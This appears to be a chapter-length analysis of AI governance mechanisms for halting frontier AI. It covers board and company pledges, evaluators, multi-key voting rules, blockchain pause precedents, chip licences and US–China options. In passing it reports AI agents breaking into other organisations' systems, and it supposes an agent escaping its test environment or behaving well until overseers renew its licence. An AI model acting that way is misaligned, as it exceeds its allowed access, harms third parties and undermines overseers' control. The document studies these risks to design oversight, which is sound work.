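On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board controlled the non-profit at the top of OpenAI's structure, and investors had no formal power to overrule it.

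But the staff could leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, could hire them. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit as president. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and he later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

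OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so this was not a failed halt. The directors also gave the public and the staff few details. Employees might have reacted differently to a two-week pause backed by clear evidence of danger, especially since they would have kept their leader.

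The episode still shows a limit on a board's authority. Formally, a majority of the six directors could decide, but the staff and the main funder, who had no votes, could together reverse the decision because the company couldn't run without them. A board that expects the same response to an unpopular halt may never order one, and to outsiders it would look as if the board had found no reason to act.

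### Anthropic's changed pledge

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to decide in advance when it would halt. The policy's levels of required safeguards implied that the company would temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. The pledge did not depend on what competitors did.

In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to GovAI, the new policy also gives Anthropic a way to state publicly that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even if it carries on itself.

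Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic added that companies may be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help, so an unconditional promise could have committed it to an indefinite pause.

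A lone pause might reduce the danger very little if a rival would build an equally dangerous model a month later with worse safeguards. But this argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside the company. If Anthropic's own agents are breaking into other firms' systems, pausing those agents prevents harm whatever its rivals do.

The condition will also seldom hold, because leading developers often overtake one another within months and few ever have a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead. A pledge that applies only to a company comfortably ahead offers little protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

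OpenAI had made a similar exception ten months earlier. According to Fortune (2025), it said it might consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. When two competitors each make restraint depend on the other, each can truthfully cite the other's conduct as its reason for abandoning restraint.

Both changes left the power to halt in place. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in August, six months after dropping its promise. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. But the company had given up its duty to stop, so staff, directors and customers no longer had a clear promise to point to if executives refused.

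Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing development means companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Axios adds that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure. The pauses of 2026 followed public incidents or findings about a specific model, when continuing might also have damaged the company, so they are weaker evidence of what executives would do about a danger that nobody outside had noticed.

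### Evaluators, auditors and board committees

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies should embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match the commitment. As reported, these pledges do not appear to give the evaluators authority to order a halt.

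To investigate the Hugging Face incident, for example, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (METR, 2026). They had no power to stop a run, but they published their own report. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the additional access METR wants for future investigations, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. All of these would make an evaluator better informed and less reliant on management's account, but none would give it a say in whether to halt.

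OpenAI did not need its reviewers' agreement to resume training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the reviewers, METR and Redwood, said they had not verified the company's fixes for the flaws they had found in an earlier pilot review, though OpenAI may have fixed them properly.

Evaluators can still bring about a halt indirectly, by persuading executives, alerting a government office or publishing their findings. How well this works depends on their contract with the company. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish can report only to people inside the company, who may not want to stop. A company could go further and promise to pause whenever its evaluator asked. This would give the evaluator real power, but the company could take it away if it were free to end the contract.

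On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives no one new legal power to order a halt, including the person Trump said he would name to oversee it.

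Auditors ordinarily examine and report, and no account of the accord suggests that these auditors could do more. A board committee could have more power, because a board can direct its executives and can delegate that power. Whether a committee could order a halt depends on what its board allows. OpenAI's committee can already halt releases. If an auditor there found a dangerous training run and management disagreed, the auditor would have to convince the committee's directors. Those directors depend on management for much of their information, and their clearest power begins only when the model is ready for release.

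## Can one key-holder stop AI and several be needed to restart it?

Under a two-stage rule, any one key-holder could halt a training run for a few days, but more of them would have to agree to extend the halt. An AI company's auditor, for example, could stop a run before persuading the others.

### What the second vote changes

In the earlier comparison of voting rules, three key-holders each recognise 80% of real dangers and err in 5% of harmless cases. If any one of them can order a three-day halt, there is a halt in 99.2% of dangerous cases and 14.3% of harmless ones. If two of the three must then vote to extend it, and nobody has changed their mind, the halt is extended in 89.6% of all dangerous cases and 0.7% of all harmless ones.

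| Key-holders who see a danger | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 85.7% | The system never stops |
| One | 9.6% | 13.5% | It stops for three days, then runs again |
| Two or three | 89.6% | 0.7% | It stays halted |

The second vote limits nearly all false halts to three days, but it also lets some dangerous systems restart. After the third day, 10.4% of dangerous systems are running, the same share as if two of three key-holders had been required from the start. If a dangerous system would have done no harm in those three days anyway, the first stage only adds short false halts.

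The first stage helps if the harm would have come within those three days, for example because agents are breaking into another firm's systems, or if the other key-holders were just out of reach. Otherwise its value depends on what people learn while the system is stopped. Suppose that after three days of investigation, each key-holder who missed a real danger has a 50% chance of recognising it, and each key-holder who doubted a false alarm has a 5% chance of being persuaded by it. If those who already believed there was a danger don't change their minds, the halt lasts beyond the three days in 96.8% of dangerous cases and 2.0% of harmless ones.

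Whether that is worth the extra short halts depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 1%, and that a three-day false halt does a tenth as much harm as a lasting one. The two-stage rule then has a lower expected loss than either requiring two of three votes from the start or letting any one key-holder order a lasting halt, if a missed halt does between about 35 and 450 times as much harm as a lasting false halt. Below that range, requiring two votes from the start is better, and above it, one vote should be enough for a lasting halt.

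### Voting to restart instead of voting to extend

A halt could also continue until enough key-holders agree to end it. Under a two-of-three rule, this gives the same result as requiring a vote to extend the halt, unless a key-holder is missing. In the last column of the table, each key-holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable for both votes.

| After the first three days, the halt | Everyone votes: dangers halted / false halts | Some are out of reach |
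|---|---|---|
| ends unless two of three extend it | 89.6% / 0.7% | 81% / 0.6% |
| continues until two of three agree to restart | 89.6% / 0.7% | 91% / 3.0% |
| continues until all three agree to restart | 99.2% / 14.3% | 98% / 12.9% |

Requiring every key-holder to agree to a restart in effect removes the second stage, because one captured key-holder could halt a harmless system and keep it off indefinitely. If any two of three key-holders can restart it, the captured one can keep it off only if another refuses to restart it or is absent.

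The middle design also gives the developer better incentives. Under an extension rule, a developer that wants to resume gains whenever a key-holder misses the vote, but under a restart rule it has a strong reason to find the missing key-holder and show them the evidence.

### Emergency pauses on blockchains

The nearest thing to a test of these designs comes from blockchains, which are ledgers shared by many independently run computers. Blockchain programs called protocols lend, exchange or store digital money. A thief who finds a flaw can empty one within minutes, and nobody can simply reverse the payments. Many protocols therefore let one guardian or a small group pause them, but require a larger majority to change the software or recover the money. In 2024, the lending protocol Liqwid held a vote on a "kill switch" that its core team could use with a single signature, alongside a pause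 that needed four signatures.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and verifies the timing and outcome of 52 interventions.

| Who could intervene | Usual time to contain the attack | Cases | Average containment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key-holders | About 30 minutes | 38 | 38% |
| A council with delegated powers | 60–90 minutes | 9 | 54% |
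| A vote of the community | Days to weeks | 5 | 88% |

The times are in the expected order, but the fastest group has the lowest score. Elem and Talmon consider the councils the best compromise, though nine cases are few and the three groups did not face the same attacks. They also warn that the high score for votes comes from a small, mixed set of cases, several of which involved recovering money that someone else had already frozen. The data therefore support using a quick freeze followed by a slower vote more than they support ranking the three groups.

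The response to the Cetus theft in May 2025 followed that sequence. Attackers took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Validators, who run the computers that process Sui's transactions, refused to handle anything from two of the attackers' addresses, which froze $162 million. Moving the money back required a change to the software, so Cetus asked for a vote. Holders of 90.9% of the voting stake agreed, and the Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. The freeze itself took many validators acting together, so the case shows that the sequence can work but not that one person should be able to start it.

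Thieves began stealing about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, at 15:46 UTC one day in October 2024. Its council had paused the protocol on every affected blockchain by 17:40, and Radiant had removed the compromised signers by 22:10. The thieves had got in through key-holders' hardware devices, so the protocol needed protection from some of the people it relied on, which a separate council could provide.

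A pause can also make a system look less independent than its users had believed. In October 2022, after thieves exploited a bridge between BNB Chain and other blockchains in an attack estimated at $570 million, validators stopped the entire chain. This limited the losses but suspended everyone else's transactions. Elem and Talmon describe the drawbacks as broad disruption and a perception of discretionary control. They also scored 271 online posts about such interventions on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was +0.03, which they take as a sign that communities tend to accept emergency action, although it is barely distinguishable from indifference.

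Lido, which pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to secure the Ethereum blockchain, met the same objection in 2026. Its *CircuitBreaker* proposed a permanent system for emergency pauses, operated by a committee. In reply, a commenter asked how long a decentralised protocol could justify relying on a "centralized mechanism". The proposer answered that it could for as long as the protocol can fail faster than its voters can respond. The same test would justify letting one key-holder halt an AI agent that can do serious damage in an hour, but not a training run whose dangers would appear only on release.

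ZKsync, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, uses a two-stage rule. Under ZK Nation's *Schedule 3*, three of the eight firms on its Security Council can freeze the protocol for 12 hours, and six can freeze it for seven days. Lifting a freeze early also takes six. If each firm independently recognised 80% of real dangers, at least three firms would recognise a given danger 99.9% of the time. At least six would recognise it only 80% of the time, so a fifth of real dangers would get no seven-day freeze unless enough other firms recognised the danger during the first 12 hours.

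The ZKsync Security Council (2026) shrank from twelve members to eight after a vote in April. It reduced its other thresholds in proportion but kept the short-freeze threshold at three so that a minimum number of members would always have to engage. If each member had a 5% error rate, the smaller council size alone would cut the rate of false short freezes from 2.0% to 0.6%.

AI key-holders who disagree about a strange test result may need much longer for the second vote than people who can watch money leaving.

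### More support to start than to keep running

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) applies a related idea to AI agents in a formal model. In the model, people affected by an agent pay in a special currency either to authorise it or to halt it. At the end of each period, the result decides whether the agent's chips receive a new operating licence, which also caps the computing power the agent may use.

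The model takes into account how many people pay on each side as well as how much they pay. For each side, it adds up the square roots of the payments and squares the total. Five supporters who pay 4 units each have an effective support of (5 × √4)² = 100, while one opponent who pays 36 has (√36)² = 36. Net support is 64, even though the opponent paid more than the five supporters together.

A halted agent needs more net support to start than a running one needs to continue. The model doesn't specify either margin, so this example assumes 50 to start and 20 to continue, with the opponent's payment staying the same.

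| Supporters paying 4 units each | Net support | If the agent is running | If the agent is halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 64 | It continues | It starts |
| Four | 28 | It continues | It stays halted |
| Three | 0 | It halts | It stays halted |

If two of the five supporters withdraw, the agent halts, and winning one of them back is not enough to restart it. The gap between the margins keeps the agent from switching on and off whenever one person changes their mind.

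The three key-holders could copy this by letting a system run as long as two of them consent, but requiring all three to agree to restart it. Fewer dangerous systems would then be restarted, but any one key-holder could block the restart of a harmless one.

The model makes restarting hard without making stopping easy. A doubtful agent with four supporters carries on, and nothing happens until the period ends. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause and review with due process, not an instant kill switch. They exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which a separately certified safety limit must override the vote, and they consider general-purpose chatbots a poor fit. Their best candidates are agents with a definite community and damage that people can repair, such as one that allocates power on a city's grid. The higher bar for restarting is therefore worth borrowing for frontier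 AI without the payments.

The model also assumes that someone can verify each voter is a distinct person. If the opponent split the 36 units among four false identities, the opposing side would count for (4 × √9)² = 144 and defeat all five supporters. Chandra and colleagues consider the central open problem to be another form of manipulation, in which a capable agent could persuade the people who vote on it, or behave well until they have renewed its licence. No experiment has yet tested the design.

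### Halting again and again

If one key-holder can order a new three-day halt whenever the last one ends, the second vote is worthless. Blockchain developers have tried several ways to prevent this.

Once Lido's committee pauses a program, it loses its power over that program until Lido's token-holders vote to restore it, though it can still pause other programs assigned to it. Lido's *GateSeal*, the documentation for an earlier pause that also worked only once, says that giving a committee power over withdrawals without such safeguards would be "utterly reckless". The committee never used that earlier pause in three years, so it was neither abused nor tested in a real attack. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that the committee assembled and completed a simulated pause in 25 minutes during a drill in June 2024.

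ZKsync has used waiting times and rising thresholds to limit repeated freezes. In the version that OpenZeppelin (2024) reviewed, the council could repeat a 12-hour freeze only after three days and a seven-day freeze only after two weeks. In a test copy of an older contract, shown on the blockchain code site Etherscan, the number of signatures needed for a short freeze reset to nine of twelve after each use. Under the present rules, once the council has used both a short and a long freeze, it cannot order another until an emergency upgrade passes, which takes six council members, five members of a second body and three of a third.

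Under a strict limit of one halt a month, an evaluator that uses its halt on a false alarm cannot respond alone to a real danger a week later, and a developer who dislikes the evaluator might provoke the false alarm. Raising the threshold is safer than removing the power. For example, a key-holder whose halt the others declined to extend might need a second signature for the next 30 days. A captured key-holder could then stop a harmless system alone for only about three days a month, and two honest ones could still halt a dangerous system immediately.

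THORChain's *THORNode Network Timeouts*, an early design for a network that swaps cryptocurrencies, makes a halt longer as more operators join it. Anyone operating one of the network's computers could stop the network for 300 blocks, or about half an hour, and attach the evidence. Each further operator would add another 300 blocks, and once a third of all operators had joined, the halt would last until two-thirds voted to end it or an administrator ended it. Each operator could start or extend a halt about once every three days. In a network of 93 computers, 30 colluding operators, just short of a third, could still stop the network for 15 hours in every three days. The version the developers built may differ.

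### Waiting out a short halt

A developer that wants to continue can refuse to agree to anything for three days and then carry on. The halt therefore has to last longer than the work that the second vote depends on.

Lido's 21-day pause allows five days for a vote, five for a second vote in case too few people take part in the first, four for the minimum delay before the result takes effect, and seven for analysis and preparation. The length of an AI halt could be calculated the same way. If an evaluator needs ten days to repeat a suspicious test and the key-holders need two to read the results and vote, a three-day halt will end before there is any new evidence. The key-holders would then vote based on their original judgements, and a tenth of dangerous systems would run again.

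A longer first stage does more harm if the alarm is false, so two weeks may suit a training run but not a service that hospitals use. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders last up to 45 days, which is long enough for almost any test. But the secretary who issues them also decides whether to issue a final order, so neither stage has a second key-holder.

Lido also planned for cases where its voters could not act in time. Under *LIP-28*, any three of the six committee members can order a short pause. If a dispute has blocked the normal voting process, five of the six can extend the pause indefinitely, until token-holders vote to end it.

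### When nobody can agree to restart

In 2026 a thief took about $7.4 million from one of THORChain's six vaults. THORChain's software detected the theft and stopped signing transactions, and several operators then paused the whole network. That pause was due to expire automatically in about 12 hours. The developers were willing to let it expire so that basic transfers could resume, because separate halts on trading and other sensitive functions remained in place. Three operators' votes were enough to halt more functions.

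Restarting was much harder. The operators had to approve new software and agree on who would bear the loss. The developers scheduled the software for 9 June as part of an eleven-step recovery plan. According to THORChain's later announcements, seven computers that were not working held up the next checks even after the upgrade, so the restart could stall without anyone objecting.

A restart can also be too easy. According to CryptoNewz's *THORChain Developer Resigns After Vote to Block North Korean Hackers Was Reverted*, three THORChain validators voted in February 2025 to halt trading in ether, Ethereum's currency, to stop North Korean hackers from laundering stolen money through the network. Four opposing votes reversed the halt within minutes, and a developer resigned. Reversing a halt took only one more vote than ordering it, so nobody had time to investigate.

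Key-holders who had to publish their reasons would find it harder to restart AI carelessly or refuse without cause. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) proposes that only a signed human decision should lift a persistent halt on an AI agent. The signed record contains the system's evidence, the person's decision and reasons, and the scope of what may resume, and the agent cannot forge the signature. In tests of a version requiring two signatures, the software rejected all 2,000 attempts to restart with one captured key. But Fernandez acknowledges that although a valid signature proves who made the decision, it doesn't prove the decision was sound. If key-holders also had to sign their refusals and give reasons, a company would at least know what evidence might change their minds.

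Fixing the restart conditions in advance would leave less to argue about. Elem and Talmon recommend publishing a protocol's criteria for intervening, with thresholds, before any incident, and the criteria for ending an intervention could be published too. For an AI agent that escaped its test environment, the conditions might be that the developer has closed the route it used, an outside evaluator has failed to reproduce the escape, and monitoring covers every copy. Once the evaluator certifies all this, the system could restart after two days unless two of three key-holders object in writing. An absent key-holder could then no longer block the restart, and one official could not hold out for unrelated concessions, as may have happened before Fable 5 returned.

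The certifying evaluator would become a powerful key-holder and a tempting target for capture, so a second evaluator should be able to repeat the tests. Conditions written in advance also cover only the dangers people foresaw. If a developer fixed the listed fault but the investigation uncovered a worse one, the key-holders would need to add a condition, with reasons, before the two days ran out.

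## Could rival states share the power to halt?

A company that ignores an agreed halt can be taken to court. But if the United States and China shared the power to halt AI, no court could make either of them obey, and each might benefit when the other had to stop. Officials from the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and began a new series of talks in September 2026, but neither government has given the other any say over its own AI systems.

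### Three rules for two states

Suppose the two states agree that any halt will apply to both of them. They could let either one order it, require both to agree, or allow frontier work only while both consent. The table uses the earlier figures, in which each key-holder recognises 80% of real dangers and sees a danger in 5% of harmless cases. In the last column, each state is also unreachable 10% of the time.

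| Rule | Both answer: dangers halted / false halts | Sometimes out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Either may halt both | 96% / 9.8% | 92% / 8.8% |
| Both must agree to halt | 64% / 0.3% | 52% / 0.2% |
| Both must agree to continue | 96% / 9.8% | 97% / 27% |

Letting either state halt AI work in both countries has the same effect as requiring both to agree to continue, as long as both answer. But if silence counts as refusal, false halts become almost three times as common, and a diplomatic quarrel or a broken connection could stop the work in both.

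These figures assume that both states vote honestly, and rivals have reasons not to. If either state may halt both, the one that is behind can order a needless halt to stop the leader from getting further ahead. Suppose a month's halt costs the leader $30 billion and the follower $10 billion. The follower benefits if it values each dollar the leader loses at more than 33 cents, while the leader would have to value each dollar the follower loses at more than $3. But the leader can also abuse the rule by ordering a halt when it has just finished a large training run and its rival is halfway through one, since the halt then costs the leader little and keeps the rival from catching up.

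The states could make abuse more expensive by requiring whoever orders a halt to stay halted for an extra month. The follower's cost would rise to $20 billion, so it would gain only if it valued each dollar of its rival's losses at more than 67 cents. The penalty would also discourage a state that had seen a real danger from ordering a halt.

If both states must agree to halt, either can abuse the rule by refusing. It might stall for three weeks until its own training run is finished, or demand looser export controls in return for its vote. Each state could still halt its own systems, but it can do that now, so the agreement would add little to its powers.

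If both states must keep consenting, one that wants to stop its rival can let the permission lapse, without ordering a halt, and say that it is still studying the evidence. The rival would find it hard to prove that this was an abuse.

No voting rule solves this for two states, because withstanding one dishonest key-holder takes three key-holders, two of whom must agree. The third could be another state or a joint technical agency, but then either the United States or China could join with it to halt the other's AI over that country's objection. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China seems unlikely to be much more receptive.

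### Treaties that start with a halt

The best-developed draft treaties mostly avoid the question of who votes for a halt by including the halt in their terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute is an American non-profit that fears that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ is 100 times higher than the proposed ban, so the agreement would stop frontier training on the day it took effect. People could keep using today's safe applications.

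The members would have to agree only on changes to the limits, not on whether a particular model was dangerous. If they deadlocked over raising the limits, the ban would stay in place, whereas a deadlock over ordering a halt would let development continue.

The draft also lets an individual member take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions are meant as a last resort, after milder measures such as trade restrictions, unless there is too little time to try those first. Enforcement under the draft therefore comes close to letting any one member force a halt, and a member that misread the evidence could bomb a harmless data centre.

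*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the British campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. An international commission would oversee limits on computing power, and only a joint international laboratory could train models above the highest limit. The commission's executive board appears to be modelled on the UN Security Council, with vetoes for the major powers. If so, any major power could stop the board from lowering a limit, which would be dangerous if new algorithms had made smaller training runs risky. Vetoing a proposal to raise a limit would be harmless, because the stricter limit would remain.

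Critics of limits on computing power say a treaty that relied on a fixed number would likely stop covering the dangerous systems over time. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Someone would therefore have to be able to tighten the limit without waiting for every government to agree.

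A more basic objection is that states would cheat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, criticise plans for AI moratoriums in general. They point out that armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would lead others to call for a pause. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

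Scher and colleagues also assume a lack of trust, so they make verification a key part of the agreement. This answers much of the objection in principle, but the two governments would still have to agree to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### When one company's failed test stops the others

Companies could begin with something smaller. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers in AI governance, proposed that one developer's failed safety test should lead all the leading developers to pause. Their scheme has five steps:

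1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

In February 2026, Anthropic justified dropping its unconditional pledge by arguing that a careful company that pauses alone only lets its rivals move ahead. Under the scheme, the rivals would stop too, so a developer would lose less by reporting a dangerous result.

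It works like the any-one rule, except that a test result takes the place of a vote. Each additional test therefore makes a false alarm more likely. If five developers each test a harmless model, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, there is a 23% chance that at least one will fail and all five will pause. Repeating a failed test before the others pause would lower that chance but add some delay.

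A developer could also abuse the scheme through its choice of tests. One that has fallen behind has the least to lose from a pause, so it might design a test its own model is sure to fail. One in the lead might choose tests its model is sure to pass. Both problems are smaller if developers don't control the tests.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who holds the power. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, each keeping sole authority over its own models. They could contract with one another to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it finds a dangerous ability, which would make the auditor's judgement decisive for the whole industry. Or a regulator could enforce a law that requires them to pause. Competition law is an obstacle to the private versions, because rivals who agree to stop developing products may look like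 a cartel. Alaga and Schuett therefore treat the scheme's legality as an open question.

An American auditor or regulator would have no power over Chinese developers. But each country could run its own version of this scheme, and the governments could tell each other about failed tests. Each government would then decide whether to pause its own companies, which requires far less trust than a treaty that lets one country stop the other.

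### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware could enforce a shared halt even if one government changed its mind. An operating licence is a permission that an AI chip must keep renewing. It relies on a digital signature, which uses two linked numbers called keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. Renewal would work roughly as follows:

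1. The manufacturer stores the licensing authority's public key in the chip.
2. When the chip needs a new licence, it generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
3. If the authority agrees, it signs a message that contains this number and says how long or how much the chip may run.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number. If both are right, it extends its allowance.
5. If no valid licence arrives before the allowance runs out, the chip stops.

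The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, because the old one contains a different number.

The chip can require agreement among several parties in two ways. It can store a public key for each of them and require, say, two valid signatures out of three. Or the parties can divide one private key into shares, so that any two of them can produce a signature but none can do so alone.

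In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a secret among several people. To divide the number 7, for example, someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 4 at each step, so its height is 11 at step one, 15 at step two and 19 at step three. Three key-holders each get one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7, but one alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing. In a threshold signature, the holders combine partial signatures without ever assembling the private key in one place.

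If a licence requires two of three shares, the chips keep running when one party refuses to sign. If the American and Chinese governments must both sign, either can stop every chip that depends on the licence, in both countries, by refusing. The chips stop only as their licences expire. With 30-day licences renewed on different days, half of the chips will still be running 15 days after the refusal. An agent that was breaking into other firms' systems could finish long before then.

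A shorter licence would stop the chips sooner after a government refuses to sign, but would also cause more accidental halts. Suppose the chips need a new licence every day, and each government independently fails to sign on 1% of days because of a technical problem. Both sign on 98% of days, so over a month there is a 45% chance of at least one accidental halt. If each licence lasts three days but the chips try to renew it daily, they halt by accident only after three failures in a row, which would happen in about one month in 5,000. A deliberate refusal would then take effect within three days.

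The lock must also resist tampering by whoever has the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each AI chip. Each block separately checks the licence, and any one of them can block the chip's operation, so disabling one would not unlock the chip. Within the chip, this is an any-one rule for stopping, and like other such rules it raises the risk of a wrongful halt. If each of 1,000 blocks had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly blocking the chip over its lifetime, about 9.5% of chips would fail. At 1 in a million, 0.1% would. The blocks all check for the same permission, so they don't test whether a halt is wise.

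An operating licence can only allow or refuse use. Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which could enforce more detailed rules. A dedicated processor beside the AI chip would monitor the chip, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The processor could, for example, allow a data centre to serve customers but block a training run above an agreed size. Governments could change the rules through signed updates. If every update needed both governments' signatures, neither could tighten or loosen the rules alone, and the old rules would stay in force while they disagreed.

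The parts of these systems are at very different stages:

| Component | Stage |
|---|---|
| Digital signatures, including chips that reject unsigned software | In wide use |
| Signatures that several parties produce together | In use, for example to protect cryptocurrency |
| AI chips that can prove which software they are running | On sale, with limits |
| AI chips that stop unless several governments renew a licence | Proposed |
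| Petrie's security blocks | A published design |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips | Proposed, with research on the components |

No manufacturer is publicly known to sell AI chips with either of the last two. Even if one started tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would lack the new circuits, so halting them would require another method.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. A licence works much like a permissive action link, the lock on a nuclear weapon, but the United States put those locks on its own weapons. Here each government would have to let its main rival help lock the chips that its hospitals, banks and perhaps armed forces rely on. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors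 or kill switches, and argued that adding them would help hackers.

A licence built into American chips would also fail to cover AI that runs on Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tried to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened controls on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Such controls give Washington some power over Chinese AI without giving Beijing anything in return. But the more China relies on its own chips, the less a shared licence could do, unless Chinese manufacturers built it in too.

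### Can each state already stop the other?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the AI superpowers can already block one another's aggressive bids to dominate the world through AI, without any treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. In their view, each state holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. The rivals might start by spying and covertly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

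If they are right, each state has a veto over the other's AI, but this differs from the shared halts above because a state that orders a joint halt must also stop its own work. In the earlier example, stopping cost the follower $10 billion, while sabotage would cost it nothing in lost AI work. The restraint on a saboteur is fear of retaliation, and a state that believed its rival was weeks from permanent dominance might accept that risk.

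Sabotage is also much less certain to work than an order that the other side has promised to obey. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and a 60% chance of stopping it once noticed. It would stop only 42% of such projects, which is far from "assured". The victim can then repair the damage and start again.

Much of the published criticism concerns this uncertainty. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation threatens destruction that no defence can reliably prevent, whereas an AI project can be spread over many sites, hidden or protected. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clear red lines and a reliable way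 to detect when someone crosses them. A "bid for dominance" is too vague to serve as a red line, and by the time one was obvious, it might be too late to respond.

The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to share this doubt. OpenAI took more than a week to connect the break-in to its own agents, although it had the logs, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. But a giant training run is much easier to spot than a few hundred misbehaving agents, because spies can look for the data centres and their power supply.

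Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the arrangement could be unstable. They recommend that states make clear what they would respond to and how, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and consider inspections. But with inspections and agreed red lines, their proposal starts to resemble the kind of treaty they criticise, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. Scher and colleagues start from a treaty and come close to the same arrangement by adding protective actions.

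I find the claim most convincing as a description of the temptation to sabotage, and least convincing as a substitute for a rule.

A state that suspects sabotage cannot easily tell whether its rival, a criminal or its own faulty software is responsible. If an escaped AI agent attacks foreign computers, the attack may also look like a deliberate act by the agent's home government.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

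One purpose of the talks between Washington and Beijing is to reduce that kind of confusion. The two governments held the first round of the current series in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

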